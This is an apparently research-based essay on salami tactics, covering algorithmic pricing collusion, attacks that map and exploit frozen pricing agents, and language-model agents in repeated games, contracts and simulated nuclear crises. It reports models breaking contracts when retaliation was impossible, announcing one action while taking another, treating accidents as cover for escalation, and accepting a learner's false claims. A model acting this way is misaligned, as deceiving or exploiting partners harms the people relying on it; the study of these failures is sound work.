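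For comparison, pairs of agents given tables of random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, against 99 per cent for trained pairs, and took 14 periods on average instead of five. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but the return itself is poor evidence of a strategy, since random tables usually produce one too. Calvano and colleagues found that in 92 per cent of their sessions every starting point led back to the usual prices. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation, but it is also consistent with agents that have no such strategy.

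Because the agents are tables, the auditors could also read the responses directly. A threshold would appear as an edge between high and low prices, but the tables were patchy and had no such edge. The auditors also compared each agent's reaction to its rival's last price with the reaction that would earn the most in a single period. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. This comparison is weaker evidence than the patchiness, since an agent that punishes need not choose the price that earns it the most in that period.

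Training did not produce a threshold, although a table with one period of memory can hold one. The auditors confirmed this by writing two threshold rules by hand in tables of the same size, which represented both rules exactly. The first rule charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price had been below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. When a scripted rival undercut it for five periods, it punished for exactly five periods and then returned to the high price. The second rule never stopped punishing once it had started, because it also treated its own low price in the previous period as a signal to punish.

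Other tests paired the agents with opponents they had not trained with. Against a trigger strategy like GRUDGER, 77 per cent of the agents undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The threat was entirely credible, but it could not deter agents that had never encountered it in training and could no longer learn. The trained agents were the challengers here, and the result suggests that they are as badly prepared for that role as for the defender's.

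When the auditors paired agents from different training runs, prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on the scale from competitive to monopoly. They fell just as far when both agents had learned to charge the same price with their original partners. An agent with a general rule for rewarding high prices and punishing low ones should have done better with a stranger, so these agents had each learned the habits of one partner instead.

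### How an unprofitable undercut can become profitable

In the audit's most important test, the auditors measured how much an agent could gain if it knew exactly how its frozen partner would respond. They calculated the best price for each of the 225 situations, taking into account every later reply. On average, this best response earned 17.5 per cent more than continuing at the usual prices, and the largest gain was 94 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents had no way to do better, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have profited by deviating.

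This is compatible with the finding that an undercut loses money in 92 per cent of pairs. In the one-period test, the forced agent returns to its own table right after the undercut, and that table is as poorly trained for the aftermath as its rival's. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, an agent forced to make a small cut lowered its price further in the next period, and so took part in the price war that punished its own cut. A challenger who plans ahead can choose better prices during the price war, or keep deviating in a way that draws a weaker response. The agents do not find such plans because they almost never try several unusual prices in a row. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pair is in a self-confirming equilibrium, like the challenger who never tested a harmless defender.

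The 17.5 per cent is harder to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' own figure. They reported that about half of their pairs were playing best responses to each other at their usual prices. On average, an agent lost only 0.2 per cent of its profit by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2 per cent measures the gain from changing one choice and then returning to the learned table. If they are right, small gains can add up. The weights on present and future periods sum to 20, so an average improvement worth 0.9 per cent of total profit in each period would amount to about 18 per cent. But Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation as a comparison with the best response, and if it allowed for a whole plan of changed choices, the two results conflict.

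Differences in training time may explain part of the gap. The auditors retrained five pairs until their choices had been stable for 100,000 periods, as in the original study, and the average gain from the best response fell to 10.4 per cent. The other results still held, but five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

### The case for learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues anticipated the objection that prices merely drift back to a resting point. They argued that a system settling back would not first move further away, but a punishment would, and after a small forced cut both agents did lower their prices further before raising them again. This argument works against a smooth return, but less well against two patchy tables, which can send prices almost anywhere on the way back. Still, the drop was consistent across many sessions, which random tables would not usually produce.

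Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the agents' reactions may help to stabilise prices against simple undercuts, which are the only kind an experimenting agent is likely to make. They argue that the reactions would not stop a challenger who looks further ahead.

Some agents learn recognisable punishment rules. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* describes an experiment in which a Q-learning agent settled on punishing any deviation with the competitive price for one period and then cooperating again. Chica and colleagues give conditions under which a trained table prescribes punishing an undercut for ever. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a threshold, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

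Other learning methods may fill in the gaps in experience. Frick trained agents with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks instead of a table. When such an agent sees the result of one price, it also revises its estimates for similar prices, and it experiments more where it is uncertain. The agents could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, about a twentieth of the time Q-learning needs. In 36 per cent of cases, the learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. Where punishment did not protect high prices, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

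A challenger seems to have less to gain against these agents, but the 36 per cent figure covers only one-period deviations. The audited tables passed the one-period test in 92 per cent of pairs and still lost to a longer plan. The auditors say that most of their tests would work on agents with neural networks, and that it is still unknown whether such agents learn genuine punishment.

To look for punishment, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, recorded how trained and untrained agents reacted to price cuts and used software to group the reactions by similarity. When each agent could see its rival's current price, the pattern of punishment was robust even if the two firms changed their prices at different times. When the agents knew only the rival's average price since their own last change, the pattern appeared only if the firms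 changed prices nearly simultaneously. The comparison with untrained agents is a good safeguard against mistaking chance for strategy, but a rival may still have a profitable way around a pattern that looks like punishment.

All the audit's results come from one type of agent in one simulated market, with 15 prices and one demand formula. They may have little bearing on actual firms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software. It also cites work in which agents that experimented enough did not collude at all.

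### Manipulating a rival's algorithm

The best response in the audit assumes the challenger already has a copy of the defender's table. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, showed that an attacker does not need one. Their attacker varies its price and maps the frozen rival's responses. Whenever it runs out of new prices to try in one situation, it takes the shortest known route to a situation it has not explored. Once the map is complete, it calculates the repeating sequence of prices that earns it the most.

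They tried this on three Q-learning agents from earlier studies, each in the market its designers had used. The attacker needed at most 1,753 periods to finish the map, while a pair of Q-learning agents can take about a million to train. The table gives the average profits per period. In the "restrained" attack, the attacker had to keep the rival's profit within 0.04 of its previous level.

| Designers of the rival agent | Rival's profit before | Full attack: rival | Full attack: attacker | Restrained attack: rival | Restrained attack: attacker |
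|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| Klein | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 0.186 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.360 |

In the first two markets, customers buy only from the cheaper firm, so an attacker that knows the rival's next price can slightly undercut it and take every sale. Customers in Calvano and colleagues' market are less sensitive to price, and the rival there kept most of its profit. The attacker still earned well over the 0.233 that a copy of the rival had earned in its place.

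The attacker did not have to search cautiously, because a frozen agent whose table refers only to the last period's prices has no record of earlier violations. The neighbour with the fence risks a lawsuit at every step because the woman remembers how much he has taken. An attacker can violate the arrangement a thousand times while it explores, and the agent will behave as it did before once prices return to their usual level. The only loss from a bad probe is a few periods of low profit.

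The firm that owns the agent does track its profits, and if they collapse, it will retrain the agent or switch it off. Rocher and colleagues found that retraining could recover much of the loss. When the agent and the attacker took turns retraining, both tended to end up with less. The threshold that matters to the attacker may therefore be the size of loss that a manager would notice.

The restrained attack was meant to stay below that threshold, but 0.04 is a generous allowance. Klein's agent lost about a third of its profit, and Calvano and colleagues' agent lost 13 per cent, which a manager might well notice. Rocher and colleagues thought a different strategy would last longer. If the attacker steered prices so that both firms earned the same high profit at customers' expense, the rival's owner would have no reason to complain.

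Learning a rival's responses could be quick in practice. Some sellers' programs on Amazon change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day, so 1,753 periods might take a few days. Conjeaud and colleagues quote a pricing software company that already encourages its customers to exploit rivals' inattention: "schedule your most aggressive moves during their off-hours". But the simulated attack works only if the rival follows a fixed rule and the market stays the same. In a real market, demand changes and other firms come and go, so the attacker could not be sure why a price had moved.

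### Has anyone tested a series of small undercuts?

None of these studies tested a series of small undercuts that grow over time, which would be the pricing equivalent of the neighbour's tactic with the fence. Calvano and colleagues tested single cuts of every size and one cut that lasted five periods. The audit calculated the most profitable deviation, which need not be gradual and may start with a very large cut. Rocher and colleagues' attacker jumped between high and low prices as it explored.

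The 15 prices also leave little room for gradual cuts, with only eight steps between the usual price of about 1.78 and the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues found that a cut of one step normally drew the full reaction, which suggests that an average Q-learning agent would respond to the first slice.

But a challenger faces one particular agent, not the average. An agent with a patchy table may ignore a cut to 1.70 and start a price war over a smaller cut to 1.74. The challenger therefore can't assume, as he could with a threshold, that anything smaller than a tolerated violation is safe, and working upwards from small violations loses much of its advantage as a search method. He would do better to map the responses one by one, as Rocher and colleagues' attacker did.

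The missing test would be easy to run because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained tables. One could repeat their best-response calculation but forbid the challenger to lower its price by more than one step per period. If the gain stayed close to 17.5 per cent, small steps would be enough to exploit these agents, but if it mostly disappeared, exploiting them would take larger cuts.

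## How language-model agents respond to small and repeated defections

A large language model is a program that continues text. An experimenter gives it the rules of a game and the moves so far, and it generates the next move. Like the frozen pricing agents, it is not trained during the game, but its moves can depend on as much of the history as the experimenter includes in the prompt. Researchers look for its implicit threshold by playing against it.

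Findings on how language-model agents respond to defection depend on how the opponent defects. A random opponent defects with the same probability in every round. An immediate defector breaks the arrangement completely from the first move. A gradually escalating opponent starts with small or rare violations and increases them, which most closely matches salami tactics.

### Early results from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

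The first measurements concern models that their developers have long since replaced. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After the first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Renaming the options, changing their order or expressing the payoffs in dollars made no difference.

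GPT-4 may have been exploiting the program rather than punishing it, so this result may not show a threshold of one defection. After its one defection, the program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that cooperated once and then defected nine times would score 45 to the program's 5. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the experimenters told it in advance what the program would do.

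In another version, the experimenters added a single sentence telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and this was enough to make it start cooperating again in the third round. A challenger who calls a violation an accident hopes for the same effect. Here, though, the excuse came from the experimenters, and GPT-4 might have been less likely to cooperate if it had come from the opponent.

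*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 against opponents that defected at random with varying frequency. Each setting was tested in 100 games of 100 rounds, and the prompt listed the last ten rounds.

Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that defected at least 60 per cent of the time, so its play against them resembled a trigger strategy. It switched abruptly to steady cooperation when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated gradually more as opponents defected less. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and still defected in some rounds against one that never did. Unlike Llama 2, Llama 3 tolerated almost no defection. It cooperated nearly all the time with an opponent that never defected, but less than 30 per cent of the time with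 any other.

A challenger would benefit from a threshold of 30 per cent. With Axelrod's payoffs, someone who defects in 30 per cent of rounds against a player that always cooperates earns 3.6 points a round instead of 3, while the other player earns 2.1. A challenger who plans his defections may do better still. An opponent who defects at random 30 per cent of the time will defect four or more times in 35 per cent of ten-round stretches, while a challenger who spaces the same number of defections evenly will never exceed three. If Llama 2 was reacting to the ten rounds in its prompt, this challenger could stay below its threshold more reliably than the random opponents did.

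Llama 2 also cooperated more with a persistent defector when its prompt included more of the game's history. Fontana and colleagues paired it with a program that always defected, and it stopped cooperating after about five to ten rounds. With only the last ten rounds in its prompt, it kept defecting until the end. With the whole game in its prompt, it soon began cooperating again and cooperated fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favored positive words such as "cooperate" and handled long prompts badly. Even with the full record in its prompt, it made many mistakes in counting past moves and points until the researchers added the total scores. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not return to cooperating.

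None of these opponents reacted to what the model did, so playing against them could show when a model retaliates, but not whether its retaliation would deter anyone.

### One model, two strategies

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) ran 250 games of up to 50 rounds between random opponents and Mixtral 8x7B, by then an old model. Mixtral defected more often as its opponent did. The relationship was roughly S-shaped and levelled off when the opponent defected about 40 per cent of the time. The fitted curve accounted for 73 per cent of the variation, so individual games could still differ considerably from the average response.

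Some of the rest came from Mixtral playing the same game in two ways. With an identical prompt and an opponent that always cooperated, it defected in about 20 per cent of rounds in some games and about 80 per cent in others, even though Chojnacki had allowed only a little randomness in its choices. A challenger who tested Mixtral in one game could therefore learn very little about how it would play the next.

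The opponent's first few moves also affected how Mixtral played. Mixtral usually began by defecting. If the opponent cooperated, Mixtral tended to cooperate too, but if the opponent defected early, Mixtral defected more often for the rest of the game. It could therefore treat two opponents with the same overall defection rate quite differently, depending on when they defected.

Chojnacki also changed how smaller models responded without changing the prompt, by strengthening or weakening internal activity patterns associated with particular concepts. For Google's Gemma-2B, he recorded the probability that the model would defect in the fourth round after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. The average probability was 22 per cent when he strengthened a pattern associated with "sacrifice" and 69 per cent when he weakened it. Changing a pattern associated with "trust" had almost no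 effect. A model's owner can apparently move its implicit threshold after training, but a concept's name is a poor guide to whether changing its pattern will do this.

### Deviations of different sizes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent can defect less often but cannot make each defection smaller. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used games in which agents choose a quantity. In one game, agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a resource, and each received a share proportional to its bid. If all the agents cut their bids by the same factor, they get the same shares for less money. The prompt included this explanation, and pairs of agents learned to keep their bids low.

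In one example, an agent tolerated a moderate violation. Two agents had each been bidding 0.5 for a resource, and the first, which valued the whole resource at 2, was earning 0.50 a round. It then cut its bid to 0.1, but the other agent cut its bid only to 0.2. The first agent's profit rose to about 0.57. If the other agent valued the resource equally, it was earning 1.13, more than the 0.90 each would earn if both bid 0.1. The first agent decided to keep bidding 0.1, partly because it was still doing better than at the start of the game.

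By that standard, the other agent could have raised its bid to about 0.23 before the first agent was worse off than at the start. Patience was reasonable in the third round, since the other agent had not yet seen the low bid and might have matched it. But an agent that compares its profit with a bad starting point, instead of its profit under full cooperation, could let a challenger take most of the benefit.

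Yao and colleagues wrote equations to describe how the agents reacted. In one of them, the agent's concern for its opponent's profit shrinks as the opponent's bid rises further above the cooperative level. Their tests suggested that this concern falls almost to zero right after a deviation. A second equation describes how strongly the agent is drawn to match its opponent's bid. Let γ be this pull, E the size of the latest deviation, and ρ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the past fades. Unless the opponent corrects itself, the next value is

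ργ + E.

γ is a running total of deviations that decays over time, with ρ the fraction carried over from one period to the next. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and γ starts at zero. A single deviation of 10 raises γ to 10, but ten successive deviations of 1 raise it only to about 4.5, because the earlier ones have partly decayed by the time the later ones arrive. A challenger who splits his deviation into small steps therefore provokes less than half the reaction. This advantage shrinks as ρ approaches 1, because γ then decays more slowly.

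The equations also include a tolerance threshold, the point at which matching the opponent becomes so damaging that the agent gives up. This is not a deterrent threshold. In the last round the agent stops punishing because punishment can no longer influence anyone.

Yao and colleagues derived these equations from the agents' written reasoning and fitted them to the same experiments, so the equations describe how these agents behaved and are not an independent test. The prompt for the bidding game also included instructions to match low bids and to punish exploitation with a high bid, so some of the retaliation came from agents following those instructions.

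### Agents that went on trusting an aggressor

Tolerance can be much more harmful in a game with armies. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers negotiate and fight over supply centres. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that each player earned points every year for having more centres than military units. All the players could do well by disarming, as long as nobody attacked.

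Mukobi and colleagues then added an aggressor. It behaved like the GPT-4 agents for three years, or until the other players had no more than ten units between them, and then switched to a program trained for conquest. When it had taken more than ten centres, or when only two years remained, it disarmed and collected its points.

A single aggressor could exploit the other players. Agents based on the language models of the time kept disarming next to a hostile neighbour, failed to organise a joint defence, and attributed peaceful motives to aggressors "long after they have begun acting belligerently". The rules didn't force this passivity. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game with six or more players, early disarmament can be an equilibrium if the others jointly seize the centres of anyone who cheats.

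The aggressor switched suddenly rather than taking small steps designed to stay below a threshold, but it still needed several turns to take the centres. The agents let the early captures pass, as a victim of salami tactics would. The size of the gain is uncertain because Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of aggressors. They had first asked language models to exploit the other players, but the program trained for conquest was much better at it.

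By 2025 some models were much harder to exploit than others. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran in 2025, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which proved catastrophic against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. The OpenAI models' losses suggest that they retaliated too late or too little, but Payne's summary doesn't give the rate of defection at which any model began to retaliate.

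### Delayed retaliation

A defender who delays her response may seem to have none. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, studied this with pairs of agents based on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent could change its move every second for a minute, but both knew that a change would take effect and become visible to the other only after a delay. Their only instruction was to maximise their own reward, and nothing in the prompt suggested exploiting slow replies.

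Without a delay, the agents cooperated most of the time. With a delay of five or ten seconds, mutual cooperation fell sharply, and one agent more often exploited the other. In one game with a five-second delay, an agent interpreted the lack of retaliation for its defection as "patience" and defected again. Only one agent in one game gave this explanation, so it does not show that the agents generally reasoned this way.

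Cooperation partly recovered when the delay was 15 or 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues think that slow replies broke the chain of retaliation. The experiment's design may also have contributed. A minute leaves time for very few exchanges at a 20-second delay, and each agent could see only the last 15 seconds of the game, so the defection that provoked a retaliation had already dropped out of the record when the retaliation arrived.

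Nishimoto and colleagues ran only ten games for each delay. They also gave every agent the same personality, very agreeable and neurotic but not at all conscientious, and agents with another personality might have been less tempted or less forgiving.

### Immediate defection in a contract

The strongest evidence that recent models defend themselves comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, August 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer or the supplier in a catering contract. Payments and deliveries alternated over eleven weeks. The models played 4,860 games in all, under 180 different contracts, against programs with fixed strategies.

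One of these programs, an exploiter, broke the contract at once, paying nothing as a customer and delivering nothing as a supplier. When the other side broke the contract first, the models broke it in return in 89.5 to 100 per cent of games. These figures include late responses, so a model could score 100 per cent and still react slowly. The table shows the suppliers' average earnings.

| Supplier | Profit with a cooperative customer | Profit with the exploiter |
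|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 0.0 |

All three suppliers responded in every game, but Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so only after spending money on a customer that never paid. Claude Opus 5 lost more than a third of what it would have earned from a cooperative customer, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. OpenAI's older models did badly against hostile opponents in 2025, so a weakness in a developer's models does not necessarily carry over to the next generation or to a different game.

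The models were much less reliable with cooperative partners. The cooperative program kept to the contract until the other side broke it. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol still broke the contract first in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the program could no longer retaliate. It earned about 6 per cent more this way than a customer that kept to the contract. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract first in 16 to 42 per cent of games.

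These breaches were about as common when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty does not explain them. Instructions made more difference. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games. The original prompt had simply told the models to maximise their own profit, so the results show how they act for a selfish client rather than a fixed disposition to cheat.

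The models also negotiated contracts with one another. They reached 159 agreements in 162 attempts, but left their thresholds unstated, adding no clauses for breaches such as a deduction for short deliveries or the right to end the contract after a violation. The models added such clauses when prompted, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or more likely to succeed.

An exploiter that delivers nothing is the easiest to recognise, so a supplier that delivered 98 per cent of the order each week would better test whether the models tolerate small violations. The published defection rates do not help here, because they count a game as a defection whether the breach was large or small.

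### Signals and thresholds in a simulated crisis

Payne's 2026 study simulated a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale that rises to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

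Claude usually did what it had announced when the action was mild. Of its actions that scored below 200, 84 per cent matched the announcement. It went further than announced in 70 per cent of actions that scored between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but did not adjust to it. A rival who had tested Claude only on small matters would have badly misjudged how ready it was to exceed its announcements on large ones.

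GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900.

In one of those games, GPT-5.2 announced an action of 350 on turn 18 but carried out one of 80. On turn 19 it announced a nuclear campaign of 725 and chose the same action, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had pointed to the gap between what GPT-5.2 announced and what it did, and had predicted a conventional attack.

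Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he allows that it may not have done so intentionally. Either way, the threshold Gemini had measured changed. GPT-5.2 tolerated a great deal while it had time to recover and much less when it was about to lose for good. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not have been the only cause of the change.

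Accidents confused both sides in the simulation, which occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had acted knew the change was unintended. In several games, Claude reasoned that an accident of its own could serve as cover for a deliberate escalation, because the opponent would see both as part of one plan. The opponent could therefore mistake an accident for resolve, whereas the usual excuse presents a deliberate act as an accident.

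Threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. These results are weak evidence about deterrence, because the two sides were already in a crisis and getting an opponent to retreat is compellence. Threats that prevented escalation would not show up as retreats.

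Payne also suggests that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude that found each other credible finished their game in seven turns, but two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly and played for 40. With only one game for each pair, credibility can hardly be the explanation.

### Which patterns of defection the studies tested

| Study | How the opponent behaved |
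|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | One defection, then cooperation |
| Fontana and colleagues | Random defection at a fixed rate |
| Chojnacki | Random defection at a fixed rate |
| Mukobi and colleagues | Cooperation, then a sudden switch to conquest |
| Sajja and Zimmermann | Immediate and complete breach, or compliance |
| Nishimoto and colleagues | Another agent, free to defect, with delayed replies |
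| Yao and colleagues | Other agents, with deviations of different sizes |
| Payne | Another model, free to escalate |

In Payne's crises, models often escalated step by step, but both sides were escalating at once and nobody controlled the size of the steps. The random opponents and the contract exploiter followed scripts, but neither script started with small violations and increased them.

Results for a random opponent may not apply to one that escalates. An experimenter could check this by having a model play 100 rounds against each of two opponents. The first defects at random 40 per cent of the time. The second starts with no defections and raises its rate by 10 percentage points every 20 rounds, reaching 40 per cent in the last 20. If the model cooperates more with the second opponent in those last 20 rounds, when both defect equally often, the slow start has raised the model's threshold.

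The older results suggest different answers for different models. An opponent's first few moves influenced Mixtral for the whole game, so it would probably be more lenient with the opponent that started well. Llama 2's prompt listed only the last ten rounds, so it would have much less reason to treat the two opponents differently once the early rounds were no longer listed.

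## Whether learned agents are easier to exploit by small steps

None of the studies described so far exposed learned agents, people and governments to the same series of small violations, so nobody can say how the three compare overall. We can compare them one property at a time, although some comparisons rest on experiments and others only on argument.

The question matters only for agents that cooperate, and ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to produce them. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained simple agents on versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which people usually learn to cooperate, but the agents learned to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, got the same result when they trained several language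 models in self-play. An agent that always defects has no cooperation for a challenger to erode, but it also misses the rewards of cooperating. Developers therefore have a reason to train cooperative agents, even though a challenger could try to exploit their cooperation in small steps.

### Properties that may help a challenger

A challenger can test a frozen policy repeatedly. The attacker in Rocher and colleagues' paper could try out a frozen pricing agent's responses one by one, whereas Argentina had only one British response to judge by after Southern Thule.

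Piche and colleagues provide similar evidence for language models. In their game, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages about their hands, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game scales them down proportionally. Over many rounds, both do best if the holder of the winning hand always takes everything.

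A learner playing this game against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, did badly at first but began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Sometimes the learner claimed that scissors beat rock, and the model accepted this. A new learner could not exploit agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how an agent's choices affect its partner's rewards, and learned to cooperate instead. Unlimited testing therefore helps a challenger find weaknesses in a frozen agent, although some frozen agents have few to find.

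The challenger doesn't need access to the agents' internals. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), a learner observed the public behaviour of a fixed population, modelled the other agents and worked out its best strategy from those models. It earned 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. The best strategy in that population was largely cooperative, but a challenger could use the same technique to find out how much defection a more tolerant population would accept.

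Copies of an agent share a threshold, so a challenger who finds it once can use it against all of them. This is a theoretical argument, but the fence calculation suggests how much it could matter. Suppose the neighbour's land borders a hundred gardens, and any owner who sues recovers everything he has taken from her. If the owners have separate thresholds, his best plan gains him 16 metres on average, and about 40 owners sue him. If they all share one threshold, he can provoke the first owner to find it, then stop just short of it in the other 99 gardens. He then gains about 49 metres and faces one lawsuit, because roll-back protects an owner only while he is uncertain about her threshold.

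Human organisations have the same problem when every branch follows one refund policy. Learned agents share a threshold only if they are copies. The pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained in separate runs learned different habits, and two of Piche and colleagues' eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents. Even a single model can vary from game to game, as Mixtral did.

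An agent may also begin each encounter with no memory of the last one. In *SODE* (2026), language-model agents see the current match and anonymous totals from earlier ones, but cannot connect a partner with anything it did before. A challenger could take a little in every match without building up a record. People forget things and governments change, but the woman with the fence still remembers her neighbour from one year to the next. How much a challenger gains from such resets is still disputed, and an agent's owner can often avoid them by keeping a record.

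It is harder to tell whether an agent's training partners ever encroached gradually. The pricing agents almost never met a planned series of undercuts. Language models have been trained on accounts of people who lost something little by little, but they may not recognise when it is happening to them, since people who know about salami tactics fall for them too. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that training against varied partners taught agents to adapt to an opponent during a game, so adding partners that encroach gradually might help. But the ability to adapt also made the agents vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going and takes the larger share.

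### Properties that may help the defender

A program can record every violation exactly and check the record with almost no effort. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) offers indirect evidence that such easy monitoring matters. In its evolutionary model, TIT FOR TAT became much rarer when monitoring partners reduced players' payoffs, although the drop was smallest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model concerns evolving populations of simple strategies, so it doesn't show that learned agents make good use of easy monitoring. Llama 2 miscounted even with the full history in its prompt, so a defender would do better to let ordinary code keep the total.

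Agents can also respond quickly and on a small scale. An agent that trades with the same partner a thousand times a day can answer a small violation by withholding one payment, at little cost to itself. This claim rests mostly on argument, though the experiment with delayed replies supports the value of speed. The option also depends on the agent's position, since one that buys from a sole supplier may be unable to respond without a large loss.

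A program can automatically enforce a rule that a government might announce and then reconsider. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit, this worked even for very simple agents with hand-written rules. But as with a clear red line, a challenger who learns the rule knows how far they can go without being punished, and the program's owner can still switch it off if punishment starts to hurt them too.

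The evidence for retraining comes from simulations. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of agents kept learning while they played. When one moved towards exploitation, the others became less forgiving, and the population returned to generous cooperation. Rocher and colleagues' pricing agents also recovered much of their loss through retraining. However, retraining may only make up for a disadvantage of learned agents, since a person who has been cheated twice can quickly change her mind without it.

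Testing a frozen policy takes little effort from the start, but most of the defender's advantages exist only if a designer builds them in. Several designs are meant to provide them.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that could play like TIT FOR TAT in games where no single move counts as cooperation or defection. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

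1. Before the game, the designer trains two policies in self-play. For the cooperative policy, each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. For the defecting policy, each receives only its own.
2. The agent begins by following the cooperative policy.
3. After each of its partner's moves, the agent estimates how much the partner gained by not making the cooperative move. It simulates the game many times from each of the two moves, assuming that both players cooperate afterwards, and compares the partner's average rewards.
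4. The agent adds the difference to a running balance, W.
5. If W exceeds a limit, T, the agent defects for long enough to cost its partner more than the whole balance. It then resets W to zero and cooperates again.

They tested the method in a game called Coins, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. The table gives average scores, including those of a trigger strategy that punishes any departure from its own cooperative policy.

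| Agent | Its score against a defector | The defector's score | A cooperator's score with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −56 | 109 | 68 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −14 | 32 | 65 |
| Trigger strategy | 2 | 3 | −56 |

Against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a partner earned twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. The trigger strategy was safer against defectors but useless with cooperators. Separately trained cooperators move in slightly different ways, and the strategy treated these differences as defection. A learned agent therefore needs to tolerate some deviation, which a challenger can exploit by taking small steps.

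The paper does not give the value of T, so suppose it is 10. A partner that otherwise cooperates can steal ten coins without any response. The eleventh triggers a punishment that takes away more than 11 points, which wipes out everything the partner gained. Smaller or slower steps do not help, because the balance never fades. Provoking the punishment to reset the balance does not help either, because the partner loses more from the punishment than it can gain from the new allowance. However long the game lasts, a partner can gain at most T without being punished.

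A partner can take more than ten coins if it can start a new game or meet another copy of the agent, because each gives it a new allowance of ten. The limit also counts only the partner's gain and ignores the agent's loss. If the partner steals ten coins, it gains 10 points, while the agent loses 20 points as well as the coins. A partner that harmed the agent without benefiting itself would add nothing to the balance and could continue indefinitely.

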